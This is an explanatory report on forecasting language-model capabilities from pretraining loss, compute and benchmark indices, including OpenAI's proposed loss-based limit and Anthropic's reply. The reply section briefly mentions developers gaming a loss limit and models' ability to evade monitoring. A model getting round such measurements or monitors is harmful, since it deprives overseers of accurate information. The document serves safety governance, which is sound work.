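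GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results started with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37%, and the 0.76 model assigned it 47%. A model at 0.69 would assign it 50%.

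Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss is attractive for this purpose partly because it can be compared across many generations of models. Benchmarks are harder to use this way, since most modern ones would be pointless for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely mastered those of GPT-2's time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating how well loss still correlates with perceived real-world performance, even though it measures prediction rather than success at tasks.

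The figures are much weaker evidence about which ability appears at which loss. OpenAI attached the abilities to the numbers after seeing what the models could do. Pachocki wrote that it had not been at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values, and doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart. Mowshowitz also questions how much of the jump in mathematics was due to lower loss, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is a good reason to test widely when a model reaches that range, but it can't show that a model at 0.72 lacks a particular dangerous ability.

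The chart also shows log-perplexity falling much faster from early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one. Anyone who extrapolated OpenAI's trend at the end of 2025 would have greatly underestimated the fall in 2026.

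Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The LessWrong user gw (2026) similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the larger computers it had acquired. This seems plausible, and if it is right, part of the fast decline in loss was catching up and may not last. The chart plots loss against date, so it can't show whether this explanation is right. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help to separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

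### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan responded for Anthropic on December 4 with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

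Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported these figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

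GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

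These figures contradict Pachocki less than they may seem to. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had similar training after pretraining, without the intensive training in reasoning that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher than the other. Pachocki had also listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the measure, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its loss. The newest models also fit Pachocki's view. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has both a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher index score than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

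Still, Kaplan's objection is serious for anyone who wants to judge danger from loss. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general ability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Someone who watched only loss would have concluded that OpenAI's models had almost stopped improving. A low loss is therefore a reason for concern, but a high one offers little reassurance unless the estimator also knows how the developer trained the model after pretraining.

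Developers could also manipulate the loss. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese report, describes Kaplan's argument that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Companies have little reason to do this today, when a low loss is something to be proud of, but they would have a strong reason if crossing a certain loss meant stopping work. Kaplan also objected that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

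### Comparing loss across developers

A loss published by one company usually cannot be compared with the losses on another company's chart, partly because the companies use different tokenizers. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens gives the model fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder.

Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If the first splits the text into 250 tokens and the second into 225, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. That difference of 0.10 comes only from how they split the text, but it is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's chart.

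Dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes removes this problem. The usual unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models in the example score 0.325. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may need such a correction, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced fewer tokens for the same text and OpenAI made no adjustment, the chart would understate the progress between those two models.

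Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison between companies so far. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. This is good evidence that Microsoft's pretraining had reached about the level of that OpenAI model, at least for predicting code. The finished products may still differ in how capable and dangerous they are, because that also depends on what each company did after pretraining. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result for Microsoft, called its access to OpenAI's test set a special case and suggested that other comparisons might need bits per byte and different test sets.

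Anthropic and OpenAI have no such common test. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. For the same reason, readers cannot compare the 1.94 that Hoffmann's formula gives for Chinchilla with Pachocki's 0.8. Chinchilla's figure is for general text and Pachocki's is for code, which is often repetitive and easier to predict.

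Keeping the test text private helps keep it out of the training data, where a model could memorise it and then have a misleadingly low loss. But it also means outsiders can't check the result. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it.

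A test made of code also favours models that saw a lot of code in training. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor basis for judging GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. Newer models could be affected more subtly. If a developer doubled the share of code in its training data, the loss on code would probably fall by more than the loss on other text. That bias might be useful to someone estimating a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, where skill with code matters. Someone estimating its ability in biology would want the loss on scientific text, which OpenAI's chart does not include.

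### The unknown floor

Even on one test set with one tokenizer, the meaning of a given fall in loss depends on how close the model already is to the lowest achievable loss. Pachocki does not know what that minimum is for OpenAI's code, and expects that as models approach it, loss will fall more slowly but each small reduction will bring a larger increase in intelligence.

The floor makes a large difference to forecasts. The fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the remaining gap to the floor if the floor is 0.30, and 44% if it is 0.60. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, ten times the compute removes about a third of the gap. If the same held for OpenAI's models, with no change in methods, reaching 0.69 would take about 2.6 times the compute with the lower floor and about 26 times with the higher one.

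Researchers can estimate the floor on loss by fitting a formula such as Hoffmann's, but this requires extending the curve far beyond any existing model. For the same kind of text, the original Chinchilla fit puts the floor at 1.69 and the corrected fit puts it at 1.82. That difference is nearly twice the fall in loss from a tenfold increase in compute.

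## Predicting performance on tasks from scale

A predicted loss is useful only to someone who knows what models with that loss can do. Researchers predict task performance from compute or loss in three main ways. They fit a curve for each benchmark, extract a few general abilities from the scores of many public models, or combine many benchmarks into an index. These methods predict average performance across tasks better than performance on individual tasks, so they are less reliable for estimating a specific dangerous capability.

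### Fitting a curve to a benchmark

A benchmark score normally lies somewhere between the guessing rate and 100%, so researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives a common version:

accuracy = d + a / (1 + exp(−b(L₀ − L)))

Researchers predict an untested model's pretraining loss, L, with a scaling law, then read its accuracy off a curve fitted to smaller models. In the curve's formula, d is the score from guessing, a is the largest possible gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and b sets how steep the curve is.

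In an invented example, a multiple-choice test has four options, so d = 0.25 and a = 0.75, with L₀ = 1.95 and b = 40. A model with a loss of 1.974 would score 46%. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, ten times the compute lowers that loss to 1.921, which raises the predicted score to 82%. But if the larger model's loss were 1.941, it would score only 69%. An error of 0.02 in loss on the steep part of the curve therefore causes an error of 13 percentage points in accuracy. The same error has less effect on the flat parts, but models that all score near the guessing rate give little evidence of where the rise will begin.

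A developer that controls the whole training recipe can predict a model's average score across tasks very accurately. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecasts CORE, an average of scores on 22 tasks. The researchers predicted the loss on the correct answers to each of 17 selected tasks, converted those losses to accuracies, and scaled the average up to the full set. For a run of about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, they predicted 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865. This was easier than forecasting an unfamiliar model, because they had calibrated the conversions on measurements from the same comparison. The run was also small compared with that of DeepSeek-V3, which used about 2,700 times as much compute.

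Performance on individual tasks is harder to predict than average performance, partly because prediction errors on different tasks tend to cancel out in the average. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues report in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) that Owen (2024) could predict aggregate performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, but not performance on single tasks.

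*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to judge. The count is strict because it treats a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure even though a suitable curve might fit it afterwards, but this seems fair for forecasting.

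Small differences in method also changed the results. One team found that performance on Commonsense QA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend, while another team, which used fewer answer choices, found that it rose and fell. On another test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text used to measure the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, that loss corresponds to capability across model sizes, designs and even tokenizers as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Outsiders comparing two companies' models can rarely assume that the data is the same.

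In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked a question closer to the outsider's: how high a score can developers reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after the usual later training? Using about 5,000 existing model versions and 2,000 that they tested themselves, they fitted an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that should lie above the scores of 98% of models. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give scores of 83% for following instructions, 54% for the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, and 42% for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

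They then checked whether curves from one period still held for models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, too many newer models scored above it. The results on those four benchmarks are limited evidence that the curves are accurate, because a curve that was far too high would cover 100% of models and still be within 2 points. On a measure that also penalises curves for being too high, using compute reduced the error by 21% compared with ignoring it. The main tests also looked only about three months ahead and covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already reached, so they don't show that the curves extend to much larger models.

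Zhang and colleagues also found that base models were already close to the curve on tests of knowledge but well below it on tests of mathematics and instruction following. Pretraining compute is thus a more reliable guide to what a model knows than to how well it reasons after further training.

### Extracting general abilities from many models

One developer may get much more ability than another from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by using public benchmark scores to put different developers' models on a common scale. They compared 77 base models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes with a similar recipe) on eight benchmarks.

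They applied principal component analysis to a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. This technique finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most between models, then finds further combinations that capture the remaining variation. The first component roughly measured general ability and explained nearly 80% of the variation. A second component that emphasised mathematics and code, and a third for programming, brought the total to about 97%.

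Within each family, the components rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

S is a model's position on a component, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants for its family. A family with a high θ gains a lot from each tenfold increase in compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted one S-shaped curve from the components to the score on a new task:

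score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The constants β and α depend on the task but are the same for every model family. A single family often has only three to five models, so pooling families gives the curve many more points. Sharing the constants also makes it possible to convert one family's compute into another's. For example, if a model trained with 10^23 FLOP performs like a Llama 2 model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, it has 3 × 10^23 "Llama-2-equivalent" FLOP.

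To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On four tasks that other researchers had considered unpredictable, the predictions were much more accurate than those from compute alone. The team also published predictions in May 2024 that proved accurate when checked in September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The method had similar success on two benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, but that test was very small. The team held back only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

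The method needs some benchmark scores for the model being assessed. Without them, an estimator can use smaller models from the same family to find θ and ν, then extend the line to the new model's compute. This may be impossible if a secretive developer has changed its training recipe. The components also capture only what the original benchmarks measure, so three of them can summarise eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and code very well and still omit a skill that none of the tests requires.

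### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

Principal component analysis works best when every model has taken the same tests, but developers stop reporting old benchmarks once their models master them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

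score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A has a capability of 130 and scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 130. Model A scores 12% on the harder benchmark, so by the formula that benchmark's difficulty is about 20 points above A's capability, or 150. Model B has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is about 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, or 160. Both models are now on one scale, and the formula predicts that B would score about 95% on the easier benchmark. In practice, a program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from a large, incomplete table of scores.

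Benchmarks with a steep slope separate similar models more sharply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The formula determines only differences between models, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit doesn't use compute or release dates, so an analyst can compare the index with compute without circular reasoning.

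Scores near 0% or 100% are hard to use. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 1% to 2% implies a gain of 7 index points, whereas a rise from 50% to 51% implies only 0.4. So a few lucky answers on a very hard test could make a model look much more capable. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. Claude models showed some specialisation, doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may have a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field, so a low score is poor evidence that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability.

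Ho and colleagues also used the index for forecasting. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To make this easier to interpret, they related capability to time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). *BRIDGE* (2026) similarly infers task difficulty from models' scores and converts it to human time. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every six months, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of five months. Both forecasts predate most of the models of 2026, and neither allows for a change in the trend.

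### Testing forecasts on later models

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best available models' scores. They started from either training compute or release date. Some methods went directly to the benchmark score, while others first predicted general ability, measured by the first principal component or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier models and predicted the scores of later ones on six benchmarks. These were the typical errors on a scale from 0 to 1:

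| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Chatbot Arena ratings | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method was typically off by about 8 percentage points. Forecasts from release date probably did well because newer models benefit from both more compute and better methods. But two models released on the same day get the same forecast, even if one used ten times the compute. The comparison also involved few leading models, and some test periods were only two months long, so it provides little evidence about forecasts over several years.

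Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents, using models' release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted a score of 54% in January 2026 with simple elicitation and 87% with the best known elicitation. They expected models to reach 90% in about March 2026 with the best elicitation, and nearly two years later, in January 2028, with simple elicitation. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, they expected models to match the human experts' baseline around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

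Pimpale and colleagues underestimated how quickly models would improve on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. They expected a score of 66% in January 2026 with strong elicitation and 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had reported that its Claude Mythos Preview solved all of the 35 challenges the company ran, in every one of ten trials. Anthropic used its own setup, so the comparison is only approximate. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out the new reasoning models.

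### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Forecasting from smaller models would not work for abilities that are undetectable until a model reaches some critical size. Wei and colleagues (2022) argued that many abilities behave this way. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their examples included multi-digit arithmetic and answering questions in Persian.

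Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model gets each part right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a completely correct answer goes from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. With partial credit, the average score would rise steadily from 60% to 90%.

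Ruan and colleagues support part of this reply. They note that earlier studies often tested only about five models across a huge range of sizes, so a steep but continuous rise could look like a jump. With many more models, they found smooth curves, and they could often predict when performance would start to rise steeply from the results of models that scored only slightly better than chance.

Still, scoring does not explain every case. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that careful choice of metrics reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it, and Lourie and colleagues cite work on tasks that remain "stubbornly emergent". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* discusses one possible explanation, that models learn skills in discrete units. A model would then be unable to do a task that needs several skills until it had learned all of them. Step-by-step reasoning can also produce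 sudden gains on tasks where larger models had shown no improvement, so a flat trend does not guarantee that an ability is far off.

Schaeffer and colleagues' reply is also less reassuring for safety than it may sound, because many practical tasks are all-or-nothing. A long program with one serious error may be useless. Suppose a model gets 90% of the steps in such a task right and its error rate per step halves every year. It will succeed half the time after about 2.9 years if the task has 50 steps, 1.6 years if it has 20, and 3.9 years if it has 100. Someone who knew the trend exactly could still misjudge the date by more than a year by miscounting the steps. The date would also change if the model learned to catch its own mistakes.

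Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed a way to get earlier warning of emergent abilities. They found that fine-tuning models on a task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models. Researchers can therefore fine-tune small models with different amounts of data, see how the point of emergence moves, and estimate where it would be without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, this method could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

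Training compute has historically grown about fourfold a year, so that would give roughly a year's notice, but a developer whose next model uses ten times the compute would exceed the tested range in one step. The method also requires training examples of the task and smaller models to fine-tune, so it suits developers better than outsiders. Barnett and Thiergart note that early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks relied on a "safety buffer", a gap between the warning signs and the dangerous ability. Fine-tuning might widen that gap, but nobody has shown that it reliably does so for dangerous capabilities.

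### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend line

Claude Mythos Preview shows how far a leading model can depart from a steady trend. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Opus 4.6, on its own version of the ECI. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about 1.0 points above the line, within the error bars. Anthropic's version of the ECI includes hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

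A forecast that extrapolated the line would have been nearly right about Opus 4.7 but would have placed Mythos Preview's performance about five months too late. Opus 4.7's return to the old line is some evidence against the possibility, raised in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, that Mythos Preview was the start of a faster trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributes Mythos Preview's departure from the line to its greater size, and adds that Anthropic probably waited longer before evaluating it. Later Opus results are consistent with a separate, stronger class of model. Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5. If size is the main explanation, an outsider with a good estimate of compute could have anticipated much of the jump that a forecast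 from release dates missed.

Anthropic gave a different but compatible explanation in the system card for Mythos Preview. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI, but said it could not publish the details. Its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate of progress, depending on where it split the trend. Most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure the model's ability precisely, and Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. The figure of 5.8 points is therefore much less exact than it looks.

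The lead may have been larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. Anyone who extends the trend in released models to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive should allow for a lead of at least half a year, and more if the untested model is unusually large.

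## Correcting for algorithms, reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

Two models with the same training compute can now differ greatly in ability. The best recent evidence is a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety side of the company's scaling. He said on December 4, 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train Claude. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. They include models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

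OpenAI had already departed from the pattern in which each GPT model used roughly 100 times the compute of the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

The Anthropic disclosure is vague. McCandlish gave no total for any particular model and did not explain how the company counts. If a released model learned from a larger unreleased one, the figure may leave out the larger model's compute. The word "most" also allows exceptions. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculated from Anthropic's overall compute supply that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, and nothing McCandlish said rules that out. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but McCandlish accepted that the disclosure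 would hurt the company competitively and used it to support rules that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so the basic claim is probably right.

### Effective compute

To compare models made with different methods, researchers convert training compute into effective compute:

effective compute = C × G

C is the training compute in FLOP. G is the efficiency gain over a reference year or model, measured as how many times as much compute the reference methods would need to reach the same performance. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, G = g^t after t years.

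Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^25 FLOP, one at the end of 2024 and the other at the end of 2026. Researchers have published estimates that efficiency triples every year and that it improves 60-fold every year. With 2024 as the reference year, the first rate gives the newer model an effective compute of 3² × 10^25, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the second gives 60² × 10^25, or 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP. These results differ by a factor of 400, far more than the usual error in estimating the compute itself.

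### How fast methods improve

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or 2.83 times a year, and put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000. (At 2.83 times a year, a gain of 22,000 takes about nine and a half years, so the total and the rate don't match exactly.)

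Other estimates are close to this. Amodei's guess in 2025, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes, was about 4 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 3 times a year from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score with open models, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This method measures the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

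Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the factor of 22,000. They took a small Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced that compute by less than a factor of 2. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, even counting the switch from the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to only about 76.

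Scale explains most of the gap. When the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage grows because the two designs have different scaling exponents. If the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^−a with the old design and C^−b with the new one, where b is larger than a, the efficiency gain grows in proportion to C^(b/a − 1), where C is the newer model's compute. With invented exponents of a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the gain would grow as C^0.25, or tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

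Gundlach and colleagues extended their own scaling curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They estimated that at this scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers increased efficiency by a factor of about 352, and Chinchilla's better split between parameters and tokens increased it by a further factor of 3.7. With the remaining improvements, the total gain was about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year. This total is within a factor of 6.5 of the historical estimate. However, the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot.

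If algorithmic gains grow with scale, an estimator can't apply the same multiplier to models of every size. At 10^16 FLOP, the multiplier for all progress since the LSTM may be only about 20. Applying a gain measured at the frontier to a small model would greatly overstate its capabilities.

The estimated efficiency gain also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold. So a fast historical rate measured from an old baseline does not guarantee that next year's methods will beat this year's. It is safer to use a recent reference model and apply the multiplier over as short a period as possible.

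Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, made the newest attempt to break down the gains in pretraining, and they credit data more than model design. They compared model recipes from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han consider it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important. But if data accounts for more of the gains, outsiders will find it harder to estimate a model's capabilities than the word "algorithms" suggests, because a developer can publish its model's whole design and still reveal little about why it performs well.

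All these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's (2025) argument that the historical estimate may be about ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to have more compute.

### Catching up and moving ahead

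Unlike the threefold rate, the 60-fold rate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute any later model needed to match a level that some model had already reached, and finds that it halves about every two months.

A reader of the *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* post on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could beat them with much less compute and no great advance. This is a good objection, but it doesn't bring the rate down to 3 times a year, because several capability levels that exclude those models still give rates of 17 to 26 times a year.

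Someone who wants to know when smaller developers will match last year's best model should use a catch-up rate, but estimating the next leading model requires the rate at the frontier, where nobody has yet demonstrated a method that needs less compute. OpenAI described the same pattern in older systems. AlphaZero matched the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero a year later with 8 times less compute, and a rerun of the company's Dota 2 system needed 5 times less after only three months. The rate was much lower over a longer period. The compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

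The frontier rate has probably risen in 2026. METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

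A rough calculation shows what this could mean for efficiency. Suppose the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and that before the acceleration compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 12-fold. Progress 1.9 times as fast then requires effective compute to grow 12^1.9, or about 112-fold, a year. If compute still grows fourfold, efficiency must grow about 28-fold. Replacing 1.9 with METR's interval gives a range of 10 to about 260. These figures are calculated from assumptions, not measured, and "efficiency" here includes everything Anthropic does after pretraining. Still, they make McCandlish's figure less surprising and suggest that the old threefold rate would underestimate a leading model of late 2026.

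### Reinforcement learning

A simple FLOP total counts operations in reinforcement learning and pretraining equally, although those in reinforcement learning can add much more ability. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from the same pretrained model and received further training in reasoning. o1 scored 77% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, compared with 50%. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training used less than 10% of the compute needed to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for further pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

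Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 10. A model with 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning has a raw total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but on tasks that benefit from reasoning it should perform like a non-reasoning model trained with about 10^26 FLOP. For those tasks, the raw total is too low by a factor of about 9. The factor of 10 already includes the effect of letting the model reason at length before it answers, so estimates should not include a separate correction for ordinary reasoning.

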